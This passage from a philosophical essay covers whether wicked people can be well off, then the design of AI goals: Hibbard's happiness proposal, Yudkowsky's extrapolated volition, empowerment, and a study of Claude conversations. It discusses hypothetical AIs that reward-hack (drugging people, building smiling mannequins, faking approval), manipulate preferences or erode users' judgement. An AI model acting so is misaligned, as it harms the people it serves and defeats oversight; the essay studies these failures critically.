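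Heathwood tests this on an example from Feldman, in which a terrorist hates children, wants nothing more than to see them suffer, and spends his life successfully terrorising them. Heathwood accepts that the terrorist is well off. He makes this easier to believe by pointing out that it doesn't follow that it is good that the terrorist is well off, or that anyone should let him continue. We can also rank lives by virtue, dignity or achievement, and the terrorist's life may come near the bottom on all of these. If we would hate to see our own child live like that, this may be because we want our children to be morally good, not only well off.

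He adds that we are outraged partly *because* the terrorist is doing so well despite being a horrible person. If his life were going badly for him, there would be no such injustice.

Badhwar could answer that the terrorist is happy but has no well-being, and that we are outraged because he doesn't deserve his happiness. But she also holds that a man with bad values gains nothing from enjoying them. If the terrorist's happiness is worth nothing to him, it is hard to see why we should resent it. Hooker is in a better position, because he can say that the terrorist unjustly enjoys real goods, such as good food and loyal friends, without granting that the children's suffering benefits him.

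A different response is to count only the desires that people would have if they were fully informed. Heathwood (2015), in *Desire-fulfillment theory*, doubts that this would remove malicious desires. Someone who knew every fact about kittens, and could vividly imagine their pain, might still want to torture them. Caligula's desires would also survive. Heathwood reports a suspicion that philosophers who expect full information to remove such desires are tacitly assuming that it removes desires for things that are not good to get. That assumption would bring in objective goods, so the theory would no longer be a desire theory.

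Another example makes Heathwood's own position harder to defend. *Evil Pleasure* describes a superhero who sometimes has to hurt criminals. He never hurts them more than he must, but he enjoys it. A second world is identical except that the superhero gets no pleasure from their pain. If his pleasure is good for him, and the value of a world depends only on how much well-being it contains, then the world where he enjoys their pain is better, which many people would find hard to accept.

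Heathwood can avoid this result because he does not think a world's goodness is just the sum of the well-being in it. It may also matter whether people deserve their well-being and whether it comes from something base. He also holds that if something would benefit the terrorist, the terrorist has a reason to pursue it, but others need not have a reason to help. This seems a sensible way to keep the theory. Its drawback is that Heathwood has to make exceptions to the ordinary view that if something would be good for a person, others have at least a small reason to provide it.

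Decision-makers can also disregard malice without taking a view on whether satisfying it benefits the malicious person. The economist John Harsanyi wanted policy to maximise the satisfaction of people's preferences, but he excluded preferences that arise from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, finds it unclear whether Harsanyi thought that satisfying such preferences does the person no good, or only that society should not count them.

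In this later paper Heathwood does exclude some desires, though not for being malicious. He counts a desire only if the person is genuinely attracted to its object, not merely disposed to pursue it. For example, a smoker who is quitting may want, on balance, not to smoke, and succeed every day for a month. The month is still miserable, because smoking appeals to him and abstaining doesn't.

On Heathwood's revised theory, the Mafioso may not benefit at all when he forces himself to obey his code. Caligula gains more from his cruelty because he loves it. So on this theory, the man who is cruel from principle may be worse off than the man who is cruel for pleasure, even though the first has more self-control.

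### Cruelty and contentment in real people

Philosophers can stipulate that Fred is content, but how often people like him are content is a factual question. Kneer and Haybron report a consensus among well-being researchers that moral people tend to be happier than immoral ones. That would make sense if kind people have more friends and dishonest people get into more trouble. But a thief who is miserable in prison might have been cheerful if nobody had caught him.

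People with psychopathic traits are an imperfect test of whether an evil person can live well. They can hurt others without remorse, but psychologists also count impulsiveness, irresponsibility and a lack of realistic long-term goals among the signs of psychopathy. A man with all of these traits may lose one job after another and quarrel with everyone he lives with. If he says he is dissatisfied with his life, the cause could be his inability to stick to a plan, and a kind man with the same problem might be just as dissatisfied.

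The psychopath is a poor example of a self-determined mind. Unlike Caligula, many people with psychopathic traits act on impulse. To learn whether callousness makes people less satisfied, researchers would have to compare callous people who plan well with kind people who plan equally well, and follow both groups long enough to see how their lives turn out. Even if the result were clear, philosophers could still disagree about whether a satisfied callous person was living well.

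### Whether people call a contented wrongdoer happy

Psychologists have also asked ordinary people about characters much like Fred. In one story used by Phillips and colleagues, a nurse called Sarah works at a children's hospital. She feels good almost every day, rarely feels sad or lonely, and is highly satisfied with her life. In one version, this is because she gives the sick children vitamins that taste like gummy bears. In the other, it is because she poisons them with vitamins containing pesticide, and she likes to think about it as she falls asleep. Participants rated their agreement that "Sarah is happy" from 1 to 7.

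The experimenters recruited 593 people, including academics and specialists in happiness research. Some read about one character, and others compared the good and bad versions of the same character. Both groups rated the bad characters as less happy:

| | Good life | Bad life |
|---|---|---|
| One version read | 6.34 | 5.44 |
| Both versions read | 6.48 | 5.63 |

The specialists showed the effect as much as everyone else. These averages exclude anyone who wrongly answered a question about the character's feelings, for instance by denying that Sarah usually felt good.

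People might call bad characters less happy simply because they don't want those characters to have good things. To test this, the experimenters showed some people a lecture on the harmful effects of happiness. These viewers came to value happiness less, but the gap between the happiness ratings of good and bad characters stayed about the same. In another experiment, with 201 people, a white supremacist who had devoted his life to violent terrorism was rated happier (5.74) than a shallow liar who used people to get ahead (5.23). If dislike were the explanation, the terrorist should have had the lower rating. Phillips and colleagues suggest that his life may have seemed to have a deeper meaning.

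To check whether people doubted that the bad characters felt good, they also asked 203 people to rate either whether a character was happy or whether she felt good. On average, bad characters were rated less happy than good ones (5.87 against 6.59) but as feeling almost as good (6.57 against 6.60). A further experiment with 400 people compared immorality with misfortunes such as poverty or a terrible job. Once people knew that the characters felt good and were satisfied, misfortune made little difference to their ratings (6.20 against 6.49, which could be chance), but immorality still lowered them (4.93 against 6.29). Phillips and colleagues conclude that being morally good is part of what people ordinarily mean by "happy".

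Kneer and Haybron disagree. They point out that the bad characters in the first experiment scored well above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so people thought they were happy, only somewhat less so than the good ones. This doesn't support Plato's claim that the wicked are unhappy. In the experiment with the lecture, however, the bad characters averaged 3.88, slightly below the midpoint.

Kneer and Haybron think that people take extreme wickedness as a sign of inner turmoil, and do not fully believe a story that denies it. The first experiment gives this some support. Of the 279 people who read both versions, 95 got at least one question about the characters' feelings wrong, and the effect of morality was stronger when the experimenters included people who made such mistakes. Nearly half of the explanations participants gave for their ratings were that the two characters felt differently, although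 the story described their feelings identically. Only about 22% were that morality itself mattered to happiness.

*No Peace for the Wicked?* (Prinzing and Fredrickson, 2023) tested a version of this explanation. A summary on the Cognitive Science Society's blog describes one character, Tom, who enjoys his job at a college and is always in a great mood, but steals from students, frames other students for the thefts, and spends the money on alcohol. People thought characters like Tom had less inner harmony, and this statistically accounted for their lower happiness ratings. In a second study, some stories stated clearly that the character was at peace with himself, and people who read these rated bad characters as no less happy than good ones.

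This fits the earlier finding that bad characters seemed to feel just as good, because someone can be in a good mood most days without being at peace with himself. It also suggests that most people would call Caligula happy if they really believed he had no inner conflict. The evidence is fairly strong for the Americans in these studies. Prinzing and Fredrickson's 2022 preprint reported similar effects of moral judgements in three experiments with 1,185 people in total.

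None of these experiments can show whether premise (2) is true. If Phillips and colleagues are right, "happy" might combine two ideas, feeling good and being good. Kneer and Haybron point out that calling one person happier than another would then be unclear, since she might feel better or just be more honest. A philosopher could reasonably use separate words for the two ideas. The results would matter more if people used "happy" to mean that a life is going well for the person living it, because the experiments would then show what people believe about well-being.

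People can be wrong about well-being, just as most people once wrongly thought whales were fish. Their opinions are some evidence, especially if they survive careful thought, but to refute a philosopher who disagrees, we would have to find a mistake in her reasoning. Even if everyone agreed to reserve the word "happy" for good people, we would still have to decide whether feeling as he does and getting everything he wants makes Caligula's life good for him.

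## Whether an AI should aim at people's happiness or at their choices

Anyone who builds an AI to serve people has to give it a goal, even though philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. Between 2001 and 2006, Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued about whether human happiness was an adequate goal. Hibbard thought it was, but Yudkowsky thought that a powerful machine built to Hibbard's plan would destroy the world. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should act on what people would want if they understood more.

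### Hibbard's proposal and the smiling figures

In 2001 Hibbard proposed that simple machines should first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the result into a more intelligent machine as its basic values, so that it was rewarded when people were happy and penalised when they were unhappy. The machine would also learn to predict people's future happiness. Hibbard described the machine's motive as unconditional love for all humans.

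*SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes Yudkowsky's objection that the machine could satisfy its values with a pleasure drug, "euphoride", or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Testing would not reveal the problem, because a weak machine could earn its reward only by pleasing real people and would start replacing them once it had the power.

Hibbard replied that intelligence involves predicting the long-term effects of one's actions, so an intelligent machine would learn that people are happy when they have loving families, enough food, freedom, meaningful work and friends. He added that he lived for the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, yet it had never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

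In a 2006 draft book chapter, Yudkowsky criticised the 2001 proposal, asking whether such a machine would cover the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) replied in *Reply to AIRisk* that this objection is contradictory because it assumes the machine is clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, an email to Hibbard, answered that the machine's intelligence would not help. In a second email six days later, Yudkowsky explained that being able to tell two things apart is different from classifying them as people would wish. Suppose engineers show a machine three human smiles as examples of what to count, and twelve cats, dogs, boats and cars as examples of what not to count. If the machine later comes across a molecular smiley face, it can easily see that this is not a human face. But the examples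 fit "count human smiles" and "count anything shaped like a smile" equally well, so the pictures don't determine which rule the machine has learned.

That is a good answer to the charge of contradiction. It shows only that the machine could learn the wrong rule from the examples, not that it would. Engineers could add pictures of dolls and smiley faces as examples of what not to count, but this would prevent only the mistakes they had thought of.

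By then Hibbard had changed his design so that the machine would keep relearning what human happiness looks like, using people's agreement as its guide. Yudkowsky thought the new design had the same kind of problem, since the machine could now build tiny speakers that say "Yes! Good job!" instead of getting agreement from people.

### Measuring happiness and aiming at the right thing

The mannequins and the drug illustrate different failures. Mannequins feel nothing, so a machine that makes them has failed to measure happiness, and a perfect detector of happiness would solve the problem. A machine that drugs people against their will may have measured their happiness correctly. If the drug produces deep and lasting contentment, the fault is in the machine's aim, and a better detector would not help. A hedonist about well-being may deny that there is any fault.

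Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, tried to exclude the drug by having machines value long-term life satisfaction over immediate pleasure. He thought this measure also best respects freedom, because people would show by their own happiness how well they were doing, and no designer would need to write a formula for it.

Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, objected in an exchange with Hibbard (2006), also headed *Two draft papers*, that a machine could switch on people's "satisfaction centers" as easily as their pleasure centres. Hibbard answered that most of us would not recognise such people as satisfied. He said that we call people satisfied when they are active, loved and curious and have meaningful work, and that the machine would use the same standard.

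But the machine would then check whether people live in ways that most of us think good, instead of measuring how they feel, and it might decide that a contented hermit needs company. Hibbard also treats freedom as one of the things that make people happy, so the machine would have no reason to protect freedom if something else made them happier.

Powell said he would leave people's pleasure centres alone because "*I* care about what people say they want". Hibbard replied that what people say is an important part of how they express their emotions. That is true, but a woman may calmly refuse a treatment that would make her happier. Her refusal is evidence of how she feels today. If the machine can predict that she will be delighted next week, it still has a reason to treat her.

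Measuring happiness has since become easier. The *Happiness* section of a textbook on AI safety describes a model that learned from people's ratings to score written scenarios by how pleasant they would be. Touching a coin to the exposed prongs of a plugged-in charger scores −6. The textbook still warns that a powerful AI told to increase happiness might stimulate people's brains directly, which most people would not want.

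A machine that understood exactly what people want might still not act on it. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Hibbard argued that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity could learn human values. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, broadly agreed but replied that "capability does not imply motivation."

### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts his alternative with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands over box A has done what Fred asked, yet does not seem to have helped him. Yudkowsky gives four ways of saying what has gone wrong:

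1. Fred was disappointed when he opened box A, and would have been happier with box B.
2. If Fred takes box A, he will look back and wish he had taken box B. If he takes box B, he will be satisfied with his choice.
3. Fred wanted the box with the diamond in it, and chose box A only because he guessed that this was the one.
4. If Fred had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen box B.

Only (1) mentions happiness. In the original story all four favour box B, so it hardly matters which one a helper follows. Suppose instead that the helper gives Fred the empty box and a drug that makes him delighted with it. Fred is not disappointed and never wishes he had chosen differently, so the helper has not failed him by (1) or (2). The helper has still failed him by (3) and (4), because Fred wanted a diamond and would have chosen box B if he had known. An AI built on (1) or (2) can therefore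 succeed by changing Fred instead of finding him the diamond, as (3) and (4) require.

Yudkowsky's proposal extends (4). A person's *extrapolated volition* is what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the person they wish to be. If Fred knew more, he would choose box B. Thinking faster would help someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks but would see a simpler way after another week's thought. The last condition covers people who dislike some of their own desires, such as a gambler who wishes he had no urge to bet. The full proposal acts on the extrapolated wishes that all humanity shares, but it depends on working out what one person would want.

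Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, found Yudkowsky's proposal similar to his own. He argued that any intelligent machine makes predictions, so extrapolation belongs to a theory of intelligence, not to a theory of what a machine should value. Both machines would make predictions, but about different things. Hibbard's would have a reason to steer Claudia, the unhappy lawyer, towards painting, whereas Yudkowsky's would leave her alone if she would still choose the law after learning and thinking more.

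Hibbard also doubted that the predictions would ever settle on a single answer, which is a more serious problem. Yudkowsky accepts that this can happen even with one person, whose future wishes may be unpredictable or contradictory. For example, someone might not want a banana if he got one, but complain if he didn't. When a person's wishes are too unpredictable or contradictory, Yudkowsky wants the AI to consult a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing.

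### How far this respects Fred's decision

A helper who knows where the diamond is could tell Fred, open both boxes, hand him box B, or burn box A. The helper could also secretly move the diamond into box A, so that Fred gets both the box he chose and the thing he wanted. Fred can make an informed decision only if the helper tells him or opens the boxes.

In dealings between people, Yudkowsky thinks a friend should act on Fred's extrapolated volition only as far as Fred would readily agree if someone explained it to him. This is because we are bad at predicting what other people would want and too fond of interfering in their lives to do them good. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should defer to him. Yudkowsky makes an exception for cases such as parents and children.

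Yudkowsky thinks a very powerful AI needs different precautions. Suppose a genie warns Fred that his wish is dangerous, and Fred indignantly orders it to stop talking and obey. If the genie then grants the wish and Fred dies, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between this and shooting Fred. It is less clear what the genie should do if Fred, fully informed, wants to spend his savings on an empty box.

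Yudkowsky suggests limiting an AI's interference by requiring much stronger grounds for making something happen than for preventing it. If our distant future selves would probably love cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but perhaps it should stop anyone from destroying all the cheesecake. He also suggests that the AI set a few rules people can understand rather than try to perfect every detail of their lives.

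However, in the same paper Yudkowsky decides that these limits are mostly guesses about what people would want, and that the original design need not include them. Fred's protection from interference then depends on the AI predicting that people would want it. They probably would, and Yudkowsky expects the extrapolation to account for our wish for freedom. He thinks a future in which robots keep everyone safe and free of distress, but without liberty, would be a disaster.

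Predicting a person's choice is still different from letting her make it. If an AI always did what Fred would have chosen, he would be in much the same position as Florence, the horse whose ranger arranges every minute of her day. Fred might object to this if he thought about it, in which case acting on his extrapolated volition would mean leaving more decisions to him. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, people direct their own lives as much as they would want to if they were better informed. The servant who tried living in town and preferred to let others decide could continue to let them.

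### Weighing happiness against choice

A designer could instead tell an AI to value both happiness and choice, as Goertzel does in his principle of happiness, growth and choice. The difficulty is deciding how much each should count. Suppose that an AI can force a drug on someone or let her follow her own plan. The drug scores 10 for happiness and 0 for choice, and her plan scores 6 and 8. If happiness has weight *w*, between 0 and 1, and choice has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are:

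- forced drug: 10*w* + 0(1 − *w*) = 10*w*
- her own plan: 6*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 2*w*

The drug scores higher than the plan when 10*w* > 8 − 2*w*, or when *w*, the weight on happiness, is greater than 2/3. A designer who sets *w* at 0.6 gets the right answer, since the plan scores 6.8 and the drug scores 6. At 0.8, the drug scores 8 and the plan scores 6.4.

A weight that is safe today may become unsafe if someone invents a better drug. If a new drug scores 30 for happiness, it wins once *w* is above 1/4, and if it scores 100, once *w* is above about 0.08. Unless happiness has an upper limit, a strong enough drug will beat the plan at any weight above zero. The figure of 2/3 also depends on the units, and nobody knows how many units of choice equal one unit of happiness. If the designer scored choice out of 100, so that the plan got 80 for it, the original drug would win only when *w* was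 above about 0.95.

If the AI may consider only options that score at least 5 for choice, it can't force the drug on anyone, however strong the drug and whatever the weights. But it can still look for options that barely meet this minimum. Suppose it offers to manage the woman's money, career and friendships, leaving her a few decisions, and this scores 9 for happiness and 5 for choice. The total is 5 + 4*w*, which beats her own plan whenever *w* is above 1/2. The designer's weight of 0.6 was enough to avoid the drug, but it would still lead the AI to favour managing her life over her own plan.

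The designer also has to say what the minimum applies to. If it applies at every moment, a doctor's AI could not sedate a delirious patient for a night, even to restore her ability to make decisions. If it applies to how much choice a person has left for the rest of her life, the AI may have to stop her from voluntarily taking the drug or joining a household where others will decide for her. If it applies only to her decision to enter such a life, she can give up her future choices as long as she does so freely.

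The AI safety textbook treats autonomy as a plausible part of well-being and concludes that we should rarely, if ever, think we can improve someone's life by imposing an experience on her. It then raises the question of whether a list of goods still contains several independent goods if autonomy can veto the others. A designer can avoid this question by defending the minimum as a way to respect people rather than benefit them, as in the case of the vegan housemate. Even a designer who believes that only pleasure makes a life go well could then refuse to build an AI that forces pleasure on people.

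### Designs that protect people's options

An AI could try to increase what people are able to do, instead of scoring choice against happiness. Researchers call this ability *empowerment* and measure it by how much a person's possible actions could affect what happens later. A person choosing between four doors has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment if each door reliably leads to a different room, and none if they all lead to the same room. The woman whose family secretly blocked every other career and husband had no empowerment over either, however free she felt.

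Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to an assistant that suggests code. They wanted it to help without having to guess the programmer's goal. They cut off human-written programs at random points and used a language model to estimate how predictable the next stretch of each was. They trained the assistant to supply the longest stretch whose estimated probability stayed above a set level. The assistant learned to write the routine parts and stop where the programmer had a real decision to make.

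In an 18-person study, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. These results are encouraging, but the study was small and covered only one kind of work, in which people's goals are fairly clear and the routine parts are usually boring.

In the rest of life, a predictable choice can be important. A man who writes to his mother every Sunday and nearly always says the same things may not want an assistant to finish the letter. Empowerment also differs from self-determination. The servant who left town has few options but lives by her own values, while the indoctrinated servant could have a car, a bank account and a passport and still use them only as her family taught her to.

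### When an AI changes what people want

All these designs are harder to judge if the AI can change people's values. Suppose a man likes films about the sea, but a video app shows him angry political clips because he watches those for longer. After a year he prefers the clips, and the app satisfies his preferences better than it did before.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that methods which assume fixed preferences may reward an AI for influencing people in ways they don't want. It presents a mathematical model in which an AI's actions can change a person's preferences, and compares eight accounts of what serving that person would mean. Each account either tends to allow unwanted influence or makes the AI too cautious.

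The example of the app suggests why. The app has failed the man if we judge it by his old preferences, but by that standard a teacher who taught a bored boy to love opera also failed the boy. If we use the man's new preferences instead, the app has succeeded, but so has any indoctrination that works. Requiring approval both before and after the change rules out the app, but also the teacher if the boy was reluctant at first.

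We could apply extrapolated volition and ask whether the man would have accepted the change if he had known what the app was doing. This resembles Christman's test for whether a person's values are her own. However, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that better information does not settle cases in which someone's values really change. A woman who cares less about her career after having a child need not have corrected any mistake, and neither set of values is more rational. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), once we allow for such changes, we can't say what an AI should do without assuming something about which preferences count. Philosophers who define autonomy by a person's history face the same problem when they try to say which upbringings are manipulative.

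Hibbard's revised machine is especially vulnerable to this difficulty because it learns what happiness is from people's agreement and could earn its reward by persuading them. In the 2012 dialogue, he acknowledged that propaganda changes what people prefer. Yudkowsky had noticed a similar circularity in his own proposal, and in 2004 he was still looking for a solution. The AI is supposed to decide what to do by predicting what people will value, but what they will value depends partly on what the AI does.

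### Assistants that weaken their users' judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Both Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They say a person loses power over her situation to the extent that she has false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not true to her own values, or acts against those values. This standard is close to Sumner's requirement that a person's satisfaction be informed and autonomous.

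A transcript rarely shows what someone really values, so they mostly measured the potential for such harm. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, for example when the assistant confirmed a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases in which users handed over their moral judgements or personal decisions were rarer. With moderate cases of all three kinds included, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but below 1% in those about software development.

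Some users repeatedly asked for romantic messages and received the exact wording, with instructions about when to send it. A few came back with regrets, saying, for example, "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations and had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048%. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following an assistant's advice may never return to say so. But the measured rates depend on a Claude model's ratings of the conversations. More than 95% of those ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so a mild case that the model rated moderate would count as within one level.

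Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up from users more often than average. Developers use people's ratings to train assistants. If they reward what users like at the time, they may teach an assistant to take over decisions that users would later wish they had made themselves. Developers also generate training examples from written specifications or "constitutions", but Sharma and colleagues say that human feedback still plays a central role.

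Sharma and colleagues also mention another possible explanation for the ratings, which is that some people may have a lasting wish to defer to others. Their definition allows for this, because an adult who knowingly lets someone else decide need not be acting against her own values. A thumbs-up could come from someone like the servant who left town, or from someone who is gradually losing confidence in her own judgement, and a single conversation may not show which.

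If a woman wants an assistant to write every message to her boyfriend, a written rule to respect users' autonomy would not settle whether it should. Refusing would override her choice, but complying might leave her less able to work out what she wants to say to him. The assistant could first ask what she wants him to understand, and point out that the words might not sound like hers. This is like opening both boxes for Fred. If she still wants the message, a friend who followed Yudkowsky's rule would write it.

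## What a value-learning AI should do with repugnant values

A value-learning AI works out its aims from what people say and do. Some people want cruel things, and the AI will learn about those too, so its designers have to decide what it should do when someone values another person's suffering.

### Adding up preferences

The simplest design adds up what everyone gains and loses, then chooses the option with the highest total. Suppose 600 people would enjoy watching guards humiliate a prisoner. The prisoner would lose 5 units and each onlooker would gain 0.01, so the total is

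600 × 0.01 − 5 = +1.

Leaving the prisoner alone scores 0 and humiliating him scores more, so the AI orders the humiliation. It would have spared him if there had been fewer than 500 onlookers. Assigning a larger number to his suffering only raises the size of the audience needed. If he loses 5,000 units, the AI needs just over 500,000 onlookers, which a popular video can reach in a day.

Harsanyi avoids this result in two steps. He first replaces people's *manifest* preferences, the ones they act on, with their *true* preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. That removes the preference of an onlooker who thinks the prisoner is an actor, and perhaps of one who has got carried away with the crowd. An onlooker who knows what is happening and calmly enjoys it keeps his preference.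 Harsanyi therefore also excludes preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even when they are true preferences. The onlookers' 6 units no longer count, so the humiliation scores −5 and the AI leaves the prisoner alone.

Harsanyi's reason is that our moral obligations to others rest on goodwill and sympathy. No amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige you to help him hurt another out of malice. A malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality", and the hostile part of him has no claim to consideration.

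Heathwood found it unclear whether this exclusion is a claim about well-being. Harsanyi's essay suggests that it isn't. He says that a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for him, and he accepts that a person's true wants can include malicious ones. On that view, Caligula benefits from his cruelty, but nobody is obliged to help him get that benefit. A designer who follows Harsanyi can therefore build the AI without first deciding whether a cruel life is bad for the person living it.

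The designer still needs to know which preferences to exclude. Harsanyi mentions that the German philosopher Leonard Nelson wanted to respect only "legitimate" interests but never gave a clear test for them. Harsanyi leaves the problem for another occasion, and his own list is hard to apply. A widow may resent the drunk driver who killed her husband and want a court to punish him. A cleaner may envy a colleague who earns more for the same work. Both have a complaint about justice that many people would want an AI to take into account.

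The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) proposes a similar exclusion for machines in *Provably Beneficial AI*. He says they should "zero out" what he calls negative-altruism preferences, such as sadism, pride and envy. Suppose an onlooker's satisfaction is his own comfort plus *c* times the prisoner's welfare. A kind onlooker has a positive *c*, and an indifferent one has a *c* of 0. If a sadistic onlooker's *c* is −0.002, the prisoner's loss of 5 gives him −0.002 × −5 = 0.01, as in the example. The machine changes every negative *c* to 0, so the onlookers no longer gain anything from the prisoner's loss.

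Ignoring sadism does not fit easily with the rest of Russell's design. Its first principle is that the machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences, and its third is that the machine learns about those preferences from human behaviour. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell wants machines to "respond to human values and needs, whatever they are." A machine that ignores sadism does not do that, and it could not have learned to ignore sadism just by observing behaviour. If it watched the 600 onlookers for years, it would learn exactly how much they enjoy cruelty, but somebody would still have to tell it not to count that enjoyment.

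Russell's second principle is that the machine starts out uncertain about what people want, which gives it a reason to ask permission and to let people switch it off. This is a good safeguard against misunderstandings, but it doesn't protect other people if the machine's only owner is someone like Caligula, because he is the one it will ask for permission.

None of this is a reason to count the onlookers' pleasure. A designer who counts it also makes a moral judgement, that enjoying someone's pain gives a person as good a claim as enjoying a meal. Harsanyi's judgement is far more plausible.

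More seriously, the exclusion doesn't cover people who do great harm without malice. Suppose 600 people enjoy a firework display that leaves one neighbour partly deaf. He loses 5 units and they gain 0.01 each, but they bear him no ill will and would prefer him to keep his hearing. There is no malice to exclude, so the total is again +1. The exclusion also misses the Mafioso who forces himself to hurt people, because he wants to live up to his code and takes no pleasure in the pain. To protect the neighbour, a designer needs a limit on what the AI may do to one person for the sake of many, whatever their motives.

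An AI that leaves malice out of the sum may still be malicious itself. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define spite as wanting to frustrate other people's preferences for its own sake, at least in some conditions. They suggest that developers filter out human feedback that might encourage spite, and avoid selecting AIs by how well they do relative to one another. An AI without spite may be easier to exploit, but they do not currently think this makes reducing spite a bad idea.

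### Hatred that a person would disown

An AI that acts on people's extrapolated volition considers who they wish to be, so it can disregard some of their cruel wishes without a list of forbidden motives. Yudkowsky imagines a man, Fred, who decides to murder Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him, but an AI that can look inside Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and invented the justification. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a celestial being who hates nobody. He will eventually stop believing in celestial beings, but his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the AI does not treat the murder as part of what Fred really wants.

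Fred would not accept this today. Yudkowsky calls it a "medium-distance" extrapolation, meaning that Fred would need a long education before he agreed. Yudkowsky's own rule is that a human friend should go no further than Fred would readily agree to. The AI therefore overrules Fred based on views he does not yet hold. Steve's interest in staying alive is a much simpler reason to stop Fred, and Yudkowsky says he would refuse to kill Steve in any case. The example concerns only whether killing Steve would count as helping Fred.

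The AI can reach this verdict because Fred already disapproves of hatred. Gibbard's coherent Caligula disapproves of nothing in himself. If he knew more and thought faster, he would know more ways to hurt people and plan better. If he wants to change at all, it may be to lose any pity he still has. His extrapolated volition would therefore be much the same as his present aim.

JoJo, the dictator's son, is harder to predict. He endorses his cruelty too, but he has never known any other way of life. Yudkowsky's full formula also includes what people would want if they "had grown up farther together", so the AI considers how they would influence one another. If JoJo had spent decades among kinder people, he might disown his past, but some of them might learn cruelty from him.

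### Whether other people would stop Caligula

If Caligula would not disown his aim, only disagreement with others can stop him. Under Yudkowsky's full proposal, the AI acts where humanity's extrapolated wishes *cohere*, meaning that many people strongly agree and few strongly disagree. Unlike a majority vote, this takes strength and clarity into account, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%.

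Caligula does badly under these rules because he wants everyone to suffer and almost everyone strongly objects. The prisoner is less secure. He objects strongly and the onlookers' wishes are weak, but they outnumber him 600 to one, while the weak side in Yudkowsky's example outnumbers the strong side by only six to one. The prisoner has to rely on the rest of humanity, who presumably would not want such spectacles.

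Yudkowsky expects kind wishes to reinforce one another and hostile ones to cancel out. The hatred between Catholics and Protestants in Belfast would cancel, while the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, would add up. Cancelling is plausible when two groups of similar strength hate each other. But if 95% of people despise the other 5%, the minority's wishes are too few to balance the majority's. More knowledge would help if the hatred rests on false beliefs about the minority, but it may not if the majority just enjoys looking down on someone, as the onlookers do.

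Yudkowsky imagines a critic who says that people are "no-good rotten bastards", so their extrapolated wishes will be no better. He replies that to call people rotten, the critic must be comparing them with something nicer, and that idea came from a human brain. The AI should extrapolate the part of people that recoils from bad outcomes.

This is a good reply to a critic who thinks that everyone, himself included, is rotten. But, as Yudkowsky admits, it doesn't show that most people are repelled by the same things the critic is. Perhaps only 20% of people care about being nice. The other 80% might then approve a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. The rule wouldn't harm the 80%, so only the 20% would oppose it. The 80% might also vote to exclude the 20% from future decisions. Yudkowsky thinks a majority this bad is unlikely, though he calls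 his grounds for thinking so worthless. He considers it "a real possibility" that his design would go wrong this way.

A correspondent who disliked this possibility wanted some rights to hold regardless of what the majority thinks. Yudkowsky answers that an AI can learn which rights are inalienable only by asking people, because nothing else contains a record of them. He guesses that humanity's extrapolated wishes would produce a bill of rights, but he refuses to write one himself, saying he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

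That is a strong argument against a long list of rights, but a weaker one against a single rule that nobody may torture people for fun. Someone who expects to be wrong about three rights in ten can still be very sure of that rule. Yudkowsky's answer is that programmers with terrible values are also very sure of their favourite rules.

### Dennis and the terrorist programmers

Yudkowsky gives the example of Dennis, a selfish man who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. Yudkowsky asks what everyone else would advise a programmer to do about Dennis, rather than trying to change Dennis's mind. The advisers can't mention themselves by name. An adviser might like the AI to give her the world, but if she can't mention herself, she has no reason to recommend that it obey people like Dennis.

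Deleting names is enough to reject Dennis's demand because the demand is about himself. Caligula can avoid naming anyone by recommending that the AI cause as much suffering as possible, whoever suffers. To reject that advice, the programmer has to rely on other people's wishes or her own moral view.

In Yudkowsky's second case, al-Qaeda programmers are skilled enough to build a powerful AI. They keep their ordinary beliefs, but they are terrified of making a mistake that would ruin the future of Islam. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building one. They can't tell him to obey the Qur'an, because he would ignore them. They need advice that he could accept and that would correct even his deepest errors, and they realise they should follow it themselves.

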